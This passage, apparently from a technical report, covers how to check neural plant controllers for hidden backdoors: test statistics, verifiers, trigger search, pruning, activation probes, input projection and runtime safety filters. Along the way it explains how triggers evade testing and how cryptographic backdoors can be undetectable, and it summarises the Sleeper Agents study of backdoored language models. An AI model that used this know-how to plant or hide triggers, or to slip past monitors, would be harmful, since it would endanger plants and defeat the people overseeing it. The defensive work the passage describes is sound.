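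An assessor can't rely on any stage before site acceptance to expose a condition tied to the final site. In the earlier example of a second tank on the supply line, the supplier's simulator has only one tank, and the hardware-in-the-loop and factory tests use the same simulator. Replaying the site's own records might expose the condition, because the second tank may have left traces in the recorded supply pressure, but a new or rebuilt plant has no such records. Engineers can add the second tank to the simulator if they think of it, but a real site also has its own sensor offsets, noise and signal delays, and nobody copies all of those.

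The condition first becomes true at site acceptance, but a test of a few days can still miss a trigger that also needs a rare operating state or a delay like Stuxnet's 13 days.

### How much a run of clean tests is worth

Suppose each test has the same unknown chance p of exposing a failure. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the usual 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

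p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1 per cent.

The tests have to be independent, and a long run contains fewer independent tests than it seems to. The tank's controller issues more than three million commands a year, but each set of readings is nearly the same as the last. If the concern is failure during start-up, each start-up counts as one test, and twenty without a failure give an upper bound of about 14 per cent on the failure rate per start-up.

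The bound also applies only to conditions drawn in the same way as the tests. This limit matters more for a backdoor than for an ordinary fault, because an attacker can choose a trigger that the tests don't sample. The controller can then pass every test and still have a failure rate of 100 per cent at the target, even though the 3/n rule holds for the test conditions.

Even when the tests do sample the trigger's region, they may almost never hit it. Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Suppose a tank controller takes in ten readings, s1 to s10, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It normally sets the inflow to 0.02 m³/s, but one hidden unit can add to that:

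h = max(0, s1 + s2 + … + s10 − 9.9)

inflow = 0.02 + 0.3h

The unit outputs zero unless its ten readings add up to more than 9.9, which requires every reading to be above 0.9. If a test picks each reading uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chance that the sum exceeds 9.9 is 0.1¹⁰/10!, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. A 95 per cent chance of triggering the unit at least once would require about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ tests, which would take roughly 3,400 years at a million tests per second.

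Choosing the readings differently sharply reduces the number of tests needed. If all ten readings rise and fall together, as ten gauges on one tank would, the unit is active in one test in a hundred, and 300 tests are enough. Testing every combination of lowest and highest readings takes 1,024 runs, one of which has all ten at their maximum. Engineers should therefore test both the extremes and the combinations that occur in the plant. A larger network can also have a response in a small region in the middle of the range, and neither kind of test helps much in finding it.

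### Guided search for failures

Falsification replaces random tests with a guided search. The engineer defines a score that falls as a failure gets closer, such as the gap between the tank's highest level in a run and the 3.0 m limit. A program runs a test, changes the inputs to try to lower the score, and repeats. One common version, projected gradient descent, uses the network's parameters to calculate the best direction in which to change the inputs, and keeps them within their permitted ranges. If a controller gets gradually worse towards one end of its range, falsification can find the failure in far fewer runs than random testing.

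The hidden unit gives the search no gradient to follow. Outside the trigger region h is zero, and a small change in any reading leaves it at zero. The inflow therefore stays at 0.02 m³/s, and the search does no better than random testing. In a real controller the normal command also varies with the readings. This produces a gradient, but it comes from the normal control law and may lead away from the trigger.

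An engineer who has the network's parameters can search on the unit's internal total instead of the inflow. The total rises with every reading, so this search leads directly to the trigger. However, the engineer must repeat it for every unit, and in a trained network the hidden response may be spread over many units.

Gradient search can miss failures that other tools find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. In one set of 60 problems, the designers hid some failures to make them hard for gradient search to find. A deliberately simple entrant, which runs projected gradient descent before attempting a proof, found no failures. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found failures in 45 of the problems. Another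 tool that includes projected gradient descent found them in 14, so the details of the search matter. The problems are artificial, with about 12,000 inputs each, and none involves a controller. Still, a search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist. This was also true for the poisoned BADControl cruise controllers, where the search tool found one crash in 60 runs.

### Proving a bound

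A proof deals with whole ranges of readings. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network. For the hidden unit it takes five lines:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the ten | 0 | 10 |
| Sum − 9.9 | −9.9 | 0.1 |
| h | 0 | 0.1 |
| Inflow (m³/s) | 0.02 | 0.05 |

So the unit can raise the inflow to 0.05 m³/s, the most the tank's supply can deliver. If the level is 2.9 m and the outlet is closed, the next level is 2.9 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.15 m. At the normal inflow it would be 3.0 m, which is at the limit but not over it.

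The assessor doesn't need to know the trigger, or even suspect that there is one. They only need to state a property that must hold throughout the operating envelope, which here is that a level of 2.9 m or less never leads to a level above 3.0 m one step later. By contrast, methods that try to reconstruct a trigger from a trained network have to assume something about what the trigger looks like.

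Interval bounds always contain the true range, but they are often wider than it. Suppose a controller computes 0.02 + 0.03a − 0.03b, where a and b are two units that both output the first reading. The two terms cancel, so the inflow is always 0.02 m³/s. The interval method treats a and b as unrelated and gives a range from −0.01 to 0.05, which would alarm the assessor needlessly. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Interval bounds used on their own are sound but not complete.

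### Tighter bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the readings. For each unit it stores a lower and an upper formula instead of two numbers. In the last example a and b have the same formula, s1, so the terms cancel as they should. A ReLU unit has a bend in it, so the method encloses it between two straight lines. For the hidden unit, the upper line is

h ≤ 0.01 × (s1 + s2 + … + s10)

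This is exact when every reading is 1. When every reading is 0.5, it allows h to be 0.05, although its true value is zero.

Verifiers reduce this error with branch and bound, which cuts the range of readings into pieces and bounds each piece separately. If the verifier cuts the first reading at 0.9, the sum in the lower piece can't exceed 9.9, so h is exactly zero there and that piece, nine-tenths of the whole range, is safe. The verifier then cuts the remaining piece in the same way on each of the other readings. After ten cuts, the only piece left is the one where every reading is above 0.9, a ten-billionth of the original range. Testing its top corner produces a real failure, whose trigger random tests would need about 10¹⁷ runs to hit.

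A verifier can also treat "unit on" and "unit off" as separate cases. Real networks are seldom as easy to split into cases as this one. Each split can double the number of cases, and 50 undecided units can have up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, on-off combinations.

The best tools in the 2026 contest combined linear bounds with branch and bound. The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, on five of the problem sets. A problem counts as solved if the tool either proved the property or found a valid counterexample.

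| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Inputs covered by each problem | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | Part of the state space | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Safety of control loops | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A whole bounded state space | 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a simplified drone | 275 | 6 | A band of states around the target | 27 seconds | 80 of 80 |
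| Power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Changes around one known load | 10 minutes | 68 of 69 |
| Image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | Changes to one image | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

Some of the collision-warning problems took days to solve when researchers first posed them, and attempts on others never finished. Three tools now solve the whole set within the limit of about two minutes per problem, but only the winner and the runner-up proved anything on the drone set.

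The image classifier is by far the largest network in the table, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether a verifier can handle a problem. The range of inputs also matters. Each image problem covers changes to a single picture, and each power-grid problem covers changes around a single load. An assessor usually wants to cover the whole operating envelope, but the problems that cover a whole state space have at most six inputs. A controller that reads 50 sensors over their full ranges would be far harder to verify than any of these. If no verifier can handle the network, an assessor may still be able to prove the bound for a runtime filter between the network and the plant.

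Verifiers have bugs as well. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid example of the failure it reported. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an early prototype had 955, many of which its developer blames on a last-minute bug. These totals don't separate false proofs, which would mislead an assessor most, from failures reported without a valid example. The other five tools had no such answers. They include the runner-up, which two people built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. If verifiers have become that quick to write, an assessor can more reasonably ask for the same result from two unrelated ones.

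An assessor should also check how a tool concluded that a property holds. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds because an extensive search found no output that breaks it. Its developer describes those results as high-confidence but unsound. Such a tool could easily report, without proving it, that the hidden unit never raises the inflow above 0.02 m³/s.

### From one command to a whole run

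Closed-loop reachability bounds the plant's state over a sequence of commands, which a bound on a single command can't do. It starts with a range of plant states, bounds the controller's commands over that range, and then bounds the plant's response to those commands under every permitted disturbance. The result is a range that must contain every possible next state. The method checks this range against the limits, then repeats the calculation from there.

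Take a tank controller with no hidden unit that sets the inflow to 0.02 + 0.04(2.0 − level), but never below zero. The outflow d can be anything from 0 to 0.02 m³/s. Putting the controller into the tank equation gives

next level = 0.8 × level + 0.5 − 5d

If the level starts between 1.9 and 2.1 m, it is between 1.92 and 2.18 m one step later. A cruder calculation first bounds the inflow, at 0.016 to 0.024 m³/s, and then adds the highest inflow to the highest level. Those two can't occur together, because this controller gives its highest inflow when the level is lowest. The cruder calculation therefore overestimates the highest possible level, slightly at first but by more with every step.

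| Steps | Highest level, exact calculation | Highest level, crude calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.18 m | 2.22 m |
| 3 | 2.30 m | 2.48 m |
| 5 | 2.37 m | 2.79 m |
| 7 | 2.42 m | 3.18 m |

By the seventh step, the crude calculation can no longer rule out an overflow, even though the level never passes 2.5 m. From any level between 1.9 and 2.5 m, the formula gives a next level between 1.92 and 2.5 m, so a level that starts between 1.9 and 2.5 m always stays there. Engineers call such a range an invariant set, and finding one makes step-by-step calculation unnecessary.

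In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four reachability tools on 12 kinds of control problem, most involving vehicles, aircraft or pendulums. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove the required property on four examples.

| Controlled system | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
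| Drone | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Mobile robot, standard training | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Mobile robot, robust training | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |

CROWN-Reach needed nearly an hour for the drone because it cut the starting range into 1,024 pieces and analyzed each one separately. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower. The two mobile-robot controllers have the same size and task, but the developers trained the second on whole sets of states instead of single states. The second was up to 180 times faster to verify as a result, so a customer who wants a proof should tell the supplier before training starts.

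Other problems defeated the tools even though simulations looked fine. For a spacecraft approaching another, CORA's bounds grew until they were useless, and JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting speeds. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA found a proof after cutting each of four starting ranges to 40 per cent of its width. That leaves less than 3 per cent of the original combinations of starting states. **An assessor who receives a proof should check which starting states it covers before anything else.**

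None of the controllers had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. All the problems except the pole ran for 50 control steps or fewer, or just over eight minutes at most at the tank's control rate. A proof for months of operation therefore needs an invariant set. The control-loop problems in the verification contest require this kind of proof, and three tools settled all 12, with six proofs and six failures. But in those problems the designers had already supplied a candidate set for the tools to check, whereas for a new plant someone would have to find one.

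### Where a valid proof can still mislead

**The plant model may be wrong.** The tank proof assumes that water never flows back in through the outlet. If a faulty valve let 0.01 m³/s flow back, the level would rise by 0.05 m per step even with the inflow shut, and would reach the limit from 2.5 m in ten steps. Small modelling choices can also change the result. In Sasaki and colleagues' comparison, three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its requirement when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, modelled the controller as reacting continuously and found that it failed the requirement. The drone problems in the verification contest use a small neural network, trained to imitate the drone's physics, as the plant model. A proof for these problems applies to the network's version of the physics, and someone still has to show how far that differs from the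 real drone.

**The controller may have a memory.** All the controllers in the reachability comparison are feedforward networks, whose commands depend only on the present inputs. Other controllers also store information from earlier steps, so their commands can depend on a long sequence of events. If the tank's controller switched behavior when a counter reached 13 days, the switch would come after about 112,000 steps, and a 50-step proof that started with the counter at zero would miss it. The assessor can treat the stored values as extra inputs and let them take any value they could have. This covers every history but makes the problem larger and the bounds looser.

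**The specification may leave out an input.** Suppose the tenth reading in the hidden-unit example shows how many pumps are on the line, and it stays at 0.5 during commissioning. An assessor who fixes it at 0.5 limits the sum to 9.5, and any sound verifier will prove that the inflow never exceeds 0.02 m³/s. The proof is correct, but it no longer applies once the plant adds a pump. Before accepting a proof, the assessor needs a list of everything the controller reads, including clocks, equipment codes and status flags, with a stated range for each.

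**The installed network may not behave like the one in the proof.** Szász and colleagues show that a proof about a network computed in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, whose behaviour can depend on the hardware and software that run it. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a possible remedy. Hardware-in-the-loop tests on the final equipment can catch some differences, but they cover only the inputs that engineers try.

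**The harm may not break any stated property.** A proof that the tank never overflows doesn't limit wasted energy or wear from constant changes in flow. The assessor can add properties for the harms that come to mind, such as a limit on how fast the command may change. The assessor can also prove that the neural controller always stays close to a simple one that engineers understand. Sixty problems in the verification contest take a similar form, for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and nine tools solved them all. If the tank's controller had to stay within 0.002 m³/s of the simple rule above, a triggered action could shift the level by at most 0.05 m, whatever the trigger was. But a controller held so close to a simple rule can't do much better than the rule, so there would be no reason to install it at a plant like Yokkaichi, where conventional control had already failed.

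## Searching a trained network for a hidden trigger

An assessor can search a trained neural controller for a backdoor even when no verifier can prove a useful bound on it. If the supplier hands over the parameters, the assessor can calculate how each reading affects the command, see the activations (the outputs of the hidden units) and alter the network. If the supplier allows only queries, the assessor can send in observations and read the resulting commands.

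| Method | With the parameters | With queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the trigger by optimisation | Yes | Yes, but the search needs many more runs |
| Fine-tune or prune the network | Yes | No, though the assessor can train a new network to copy its commands |
| Compare activations | Yes | No |
| Compare the parameters with those of other networks | Yes | No |
| Project observations onto those seen in clean operation | Yes | Yes |

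### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse (2019), a method built for image classifiers, set the pattern for trigger reconstruction. Applied to a controller, it would start from a harmful command, such as full inflow, and a batch of clean observations. A program then looks for one change to the readings that produces the harmful command across the whole batch. It uses gradient descent to minimise

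distance from the harmful command + λ × size of the change

where λ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. The assessor repeats this for each harmful command and looks for one that needs an unusually small change.

Suppose the tank's controller sets the inflow to 0.02 + 0.04(2.0 − level) and also reads the pump current. Starting from the normal level, the level reading has to fall by 0.75 m before the controller commands the full 0.05 m³/s. If a 1 per cent change in the current reading also produces that command, the supplier should explain why.

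This search suits a trigger that someone adds to the readings. A trigger that the plant itself produces may lie far from normal operation, so there may be no small change to find. The search can also stall where the gradient is zero, as it is around the hidden unit in the ten-reading example.

Triggered actions usually make a control policy perform worse, which provides another way to detect a trigger. *PolicyCleanse*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, used this to search for triggers without the policy's parameters. They studied games between two simulated robots, in which a certain sequence of moves by one robot makes the other fail. They froze the suspect policy and trained an opponent whose reward was the negative of the suspect's. The opponent moved for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, and then stayed still for 50 steps while a program added up the suspect's rewards. The pause was necessary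 because a triggered robot takes a while to fail.

For each game and type of robot, Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean policies and classified all of them correctly. The search found a working trigger from at least 11.6 per cent of random starting conditions for four-legged robots and 36.6 per cent for humanoid ones, and never found one in a clean policy. At the lower rate, an assessor would need about 25 independent searches for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a backdoor. The trigger moves it found were not always the planted ones, but they caused similar failures.

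In a plant, the search could control the disturbances instead of an opponent's actions. For the tank, it would vary the outflow in the simulator and probably soon find that a closed outlet leads to full inflow. PolicyCleanse is therefore better suited to plant-supplied triggers than most of these methods. It assumes that the simulator can produce the trigger, that the trigger is fairly short and that the reward drops soon afterwards. It would miss a backdoor with a 13-day delay, or one whose harm the reward doesn't measure.

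BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) also reconstruct triggers for control policies, then fine-tune the policy so that the trigger no longer works. BIRD treats the reconstruction as an optimisation problem, while SHINE uses techniques that explain which inputs influenced the policy's decisions. Neither requires advance knowledge of the attack, but Yu and colleagues point out that both rely on abnormal rewards. They tested both methods, along with an adaptation of Neural Cleanse, on video-game policies that TrojDRL had poisoned. The table gives average scores.

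| Defence | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, triggered | Space Invaders, no trigger | Space Invaders, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 722 | 114 |
| Neural Cleanse | 252 | 23 | 318 | 397 |
| BIRD | 478 | 404 | 626 | 653 |
| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 880 | 952 |

Scores varied a lot from game to game, so small differences mean little. Neural Cleanse did badly because it reconstructed the triggers poorly.

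Newer attacks reduced the benefit of both specialised methods. Averaged over several tasks, BIRD recovered 88 per cent of the performance lost to ordinary attacks, but only 64 per cent when the attack kept its false rewards within the normal range, as Q-Incept does. SHINE's recovery fell from 107 to 72 per cent, where a figure above 100 means the repaired policy did better than the original. Against a trigger spread over four steps, BIRD recovered 74 per cent and SHINE 88 per cent. Yu and colleagues ran these tests to promote a competing method, so independent results would be more convincing, but the older scores clearly can't be assumed to hold against newer attacks.

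### Fine-tuning and pruning

An assessor can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Fine-tuning continues the network's training on clean data to try to overwrite the hidden response. Pruning runs the network on clean observations, deletes the hidden units that stay inactive, and usually ends with some fine-tuning to repair the damage.

In the ten-reading example, the unit h outputs zero on all ordinary readings, so pruning would delete the backdoor. But a sound controller might have a unit that shuts the inflow above 2.9 m. If the level never got that high in the clean records, pruning would delete that unit too. The clean data therefore have to include emergencies, and engineers have to repeat the acceptance tests after pruning. An attacker can also build the hidden response from units that are active in normal operation, which pruning does not delete.

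Retraining has given uneven results. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it raised the score with the trigger present from 33 to 309 in Breakout and restored normal performance in Space Invaders. In Pong, it raised the score with the trigger only from 2.1 to 3.0 and cut the score without it from 16.9 to 7.1. Riaño and colleagues' poisoned plant models also kept their backdoor after moderate retraining.

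An assessor who doesn't know the trigger can't directly confirm that a repair has worked, because the network may still respond to a different trigger from the one that was reconstructed and disabled. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2019 to find and remove backdoors in trained networks. The report describes some removal techniques as promising, but warns that a repaired model may still have weaknesses.

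Language models provide the best-known example of a backdoor that survived retraining. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour could make a model respond more precisely to its real trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find.

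Retraining might remove a backdoor more easily from a controller with a few thousand parameters than from a large language model, particularly if the new training data cover the whole operating envelope. The finding that backdoors were more persistent in larger language models supports this, but the trend may not extend to a valve controller a million times smaller.

### Comparing activations

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested linear probes on the same models. A linear probe computes a single score from a weighted sum of a network's activations. The researchers built theirs from the difference in activations between opposite answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, so they didn't need examples of the trigger. The probes separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUC above 0.99. AUC is the chance that a randomly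 chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The researchers cautioned that the way they had planted the backdoors might have made them unusually easy to detect.

TrojAI tested probes on 40 further language models, with planted phrases as triggers. These probes used labelled examples:

direction = average activations when triggered − average activations otherwise

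score = direction · activations of the input under test

The median AUC was 0.993. The average AUC was 0.998 when the planted response immediately followed the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. If controllers behave similarly, a delayed triggered action would be harder to detect than an immediate one.

It is uncertain how well either kind of probe would transfer to a control network. An assessor looking for an unknown trigger has no triggered examples to average. The questions that worked on language models have no counterpart in a valve controller, which may represent a full-inflow command the same way whether it is right or harmful.

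A detector can learn what a network's activations look like in clean operation and flag unusual ones. Vyas and colleagues found that in the game Breakout, activations differed when a trigger was present, even if the trigger blended in with normal observations. However, a real emergency will also produce unusual activations, so the detector may raise a false alarm while the controller is correctly handling a rare event.

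### Comparing parameters across many networks

TrojAI also tested whether a program could recognise a backdoored network from its parameters, without running the network. The organisers trained hundreds of clean and backdoored networks, released some so that research teams could build detectors, and kept the rest for testing. One team found that a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each parameter by a weight and adds up the results, was often enough to identify the backdoored networks.

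Two tests used policies for the lava game described earlier or for similar grid games. The linear classifier had an AUC of 1.00 on the first test's 238 policies and 0.89 on the second test's 222, where the best detector from any team scored 1.0. The order of the tests implies that the second used triggers that the game could produce by itself, like the lava arrangement. If so, the second result is encouraging, because the detector examines the network and the trigger state doesn't have to occur.

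The need for a reference collection is a serious obstacle because an assessor normally receives only one controller. But small control networks take little compute to train, so an assessor with the supplier's simulator and training code could produce clean and backdoored copies of one. Comparing the copies is difficult because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, which puts corresponding parameters in different places. Sorting the values in each layer reduces this problem. In one test on small image classifiers, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. In another test, 20 reference networks were enough to exceed an AUC of 0.95.

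The results were more mixed in a later test, in which a simulated wheeled robot steered towards a target using a laser scanner. Other objects in the scene normally moved at random, and the trigger was present when they kept a fixed position relative to the robot, for instance by following behind it. Detectors judged about 90 per cent of the policies correctly. They were less accurate on policies that reached the target more often, which are the ones a plant will want. They were also less accurate on narrow networks, at 85 per cent compared with 94 per cent for the others, so a small network isn't always easier to check.

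Backdoored controllers are presumably rare, so even a detector with 90 per cent accuracy would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose ten controllers in 10,000 have a backdoor, and the detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of the backdoored controllers and 90 per cent of the clean ones. It will flag nine backdoored controllers and 999 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine the controller more closely, but it does not establish sabotage. A pass is also only weak evidence against a backdoor inserted by a method that differs from those in the reference collection.

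Reese and colleagues reach a mixed verdict on the whole programme:

- Parameter comparison is fast and works best on small models with a reference collection.
- Trigger reconstruction takes far more computing, but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.
- Detectors easily became too closely fitted to the networks they had learned from, and a method that worked on one type of AI often failed on another.
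- Clean networks with natural weaknesses caused false alarms throughout.

They also tested detectors on less reliable backdoors. In one language task, the typical AUC fell by less than 0.05. In another, four detectors that scored perfectly on reliable backdoors gave much less consistent results on 12 less reliable ones, and at worst did no better than guessing. An industrial attacker may not need reliability, because a backdoor that acts in one start-up out of five can still wreck a machine within a few months.

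An assessor with no reference collection can train several "student" networks to copy the suspect one, then check statistically for discrepancies between the copies and the original. The report describes this as one of the most successful methods when data is scarce.

### Correcting what the controller sees

Another defence against a backdoor that responds to a strange observation is to correct the observation before it reaches the controller. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, record observations in clean operation and work out the directions in which they vary. They then project later observations onto those directions, which removes everything else. The method assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the removed part.

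Suppose the tank's controller reads three level gauges, which always agree in clean operation. The projection replaces each reading with the average of the three. If an attacker makes the gauges show 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0 m, the controller receives 2.0 m three times, which removes the trigger. But a trigger that makes all three gauges show 2.7 m passes through unchanged, because their average is also 2.7 m.

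If the outlet never closed during the clean recording, the measured outflow was always about 0.02 m³/s, and projection will change a zero reading back to that value when the outlet does close. This blocks a trigger based on zero outflow but also hides a real closure from the controller. If the recording did include closures, projection lets the zero reading through, and the trigger with it. **Projection therefore can't block a trigger that consists of a real plant condition without also hiding that condition from the controller.** Vyas and colleagues showed in the game Breakout that this kind of cleaning is also limited against triggers that blend in with normal observations.

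When the assumption holds, Bharti and colleagues prove that the corrected policy's expected total reward comes within ε of the best achievable, even with triggers present. The number of clean observations this requires grows in proportion to

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

where D is the number of values in an observation and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With ten readings, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the formula gives a billion observations, before a constant that it leaves out. The tank would take about 300 years to supply them. In practice far fewer may be enough. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies projection to programs that manage mobile-phone networks, reports full recovery with only eight clean observations. But its triggers satisfied the assumption by design.

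Bharti and colleagues report good results with the projection on two video games. When Yu and colleagues tested it, it neutralised most of the trigger's effect but halved normal performance. In Breakout, the corrected policy scored 212 without the trigger and 221 with it, while the uncorrected policy scored 445 without the trigger. The projection also increased the time needed to play 1,000 games from 14 minutes to 77. That is still under five seconds per game, so the delay wouldn't matter to a controller that acts every ten seconds.

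Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, replace a suspicious observation with a prediction. A small network learns from clean runs to predict the next observation from the last observation and command. If the actual observation differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold, the controller receives the prediction instead. The training minimises two errors added together:

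‖predicted observation − real observation‖ + ‖command on the prediction − command on the real observation‖

The second term is there because a controller can respond very differently to two nearly identical observations. An assessor with plant records can train on the first term alone, but training on the second normally requires the controller's parameters.

The tests used a simulated one-legged robot. The table gives scores for the better-trained of two policies, with the trigger present for one or two steps in every twenty. This policy scored 2,994 without an attack.

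| Trigger lasts | No defence | Prediction error only | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 998 | 2,214 | 3,113 |
| 2 steps | 64 | 679 | 3,085 |

The researchers didn't report longer triggers, where each prediction would build on the last and errors could accumulate.

This defence assumes that an attacker has falsified any observation that doesn't follow from the previous state, which can be dangerous when the observation is correct. Suppose the tank's outlet closes and the threshold is tight enough to reject the new readings. The controller still receives a level of 2.0 m and an outflow of 0.02 m³/s, so it keeps the inflow at 0.02 m³/s. The real level rises by 0.1 m per step and reaches the limit in 100 seconds, even if the controller has no backdoor. A plant that uses this method needs to alert an operator whenever it replaces a reading.

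### Backdoors that no practical search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in two situations, a backdoor can be hidden from any practical search.

An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier such that someone who can only query the original and altered versions cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. The altered version checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes its answer if it is. Only someone with the secret key can feasibly produce such an input. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which everyday internet security also relies on. Someone who can read the network might well see the signature check.

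**Full access to the parameters.** This proof covers a training method called random Fourier features, which sets the hidden layer at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker leaves the training procedure unchanged but chooses the random numbers to hide a backdoor. No feasible test can distinguish the resulting network from a clean one, even with all the parameters and training data, provided that a certain lattice problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. A similar result holds for networks with one random layer of ReLU units, under a different assumption.

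The proof for full access doesn't cover ordinary networks, in which training adjusts every layer. Both results are also about classifiers, not controllers in a closed loop. The claim that no feasible test exists describes what happens as the problem grows, so it may not hold for a very small network.

The signature backdoor would be awkward to use in many plants because the controller's inputs are too small to hold a signature. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, while ten 12-bit sensor readings carry 120, and noise scrambles some of those. A controller that has a camera or stores a long series of readings can take in more bits. The plant won't produce a valid signature by chance, so someone has to send the trigger. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out finding a trigger state that the plant reaches by itself, although such a state can still be too rare for testing to find.

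Defenders can also sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that this is possible in some cases using only queries to the network. The guarantee requires the correct answers to follow a simple enough rule, such as a nearly linear one, but does not depend on how the attacker built the network.

Suppose the correct inflow to the tank is 0.02 + 0.04(2.0 − level) m³/s, but a backdoored controller commands 0.05 m³/s when the level is exactly 2.4 m. The assessor instead queries the controller at 2.3 and 2.5 m and gets 0.008 and 0, which average to 0.004, the correct command for 2.4 m. Without needing to know that there is a backdoor, the assessor can repeat this with several random distances either side of 2.4 m and take the median of the averages. The median is the right command even if one of the queries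 hits the trigger.

This works because the correct rule is a straight line, and a plant with such a simple rule may not need a neural controller. A runtime filter can block the 0.05 m³/s command if engineers know which inflows are safe at each level, even if they don't know which is best.

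## Limiting and monitoring the controller in operation

A runtime filter can block a harmful command whether the cause is a backdoor, a training fault or a damaged file. Its designers need to know which commands are safe in each plant state, but not whether a trigger exists.

### A filter for the tank

The outlet may close at any moment, so the filter assumes that no water will leave in the next ten seconds. An inflow of u then raises the level by 5u metres, and to keep the result at or below 3.0 m the filter allows

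u ≤ (3.0 − x)(2/10)

If the controller commands more flow than the formula permits, the filter sends the permitted maximum instead. At 2.0 m the formula permits 0.2 m³/s, four times what the supply can deliver, so the filter changes nothing. Above 2.75 m it starts to reduce commands, and at 2.9 m the formula permits 0.02 m³/s.

The level can never pass 3.0 m under this rule. If a step starts with the level at or below 3.0 m, the permitted maximum is zero or more, so the filter always has at least one command it can send, which is zero inflow. Whatever inflow it lets through, the outflow d is never negative, so

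next level = x + 5(u − d) ≤ x + 5u ≤ x + (3.0 − x) = 3.0

The next step therefore also starts at or below 3.0 m, and the same argument applies to it and every later step. The proof doesn't depend on what the controller sends, so it holds even if the controller sends random numbers.

The filter reduces performance only slightly. Holding the level steady at the normal outflow takes an inflow of 0.02 m³/s, so the controller can no longer hold the level above 2.9 m, but it does not need to.

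The proof holds only if the gauge is right, the valve closes on command, and nothing flows back through the outlet. If the valve responds one step late, up to 0.25 m of water can still arrive after the filter has ordered zero inflow, so the formula has to allow for this extra water. An assessor can check one line of arithmetic and a few conditions like these far more easily than a neural network.

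### Fallback controllers

Engineers have several other ways to limit a controller, and they often combine them.

| Method | What it must measure | When it acts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The plant state and the proposed command | When the command could take the plant beyond the fallback's reach | Poorer control while the fallback is in charge |
| Shield | The quantities named in a safety rule, and recent commands | When the command could make a later violation unavoidable | Fewer options near the limits |
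| Control barrier function | The distance to the limit and how commands change it | Gradually, as the plant nears the limit | Slower moves, and less usable range |
| Rate limit | The previous command | When a command changes too quickly | Slower response to real changes |
| Safety instrumented system | A few critical quantities, with its own sensors | When a measurement passes its limit | Lost production after every shutdown |

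In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller runs the plant, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified fallback controller when a command looks dangerous. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that learned controllers should not have unconstrained authority over safety-critical behaviour. It adds that the fallback only has to keep the plant safe, not do everything the learned controller does.

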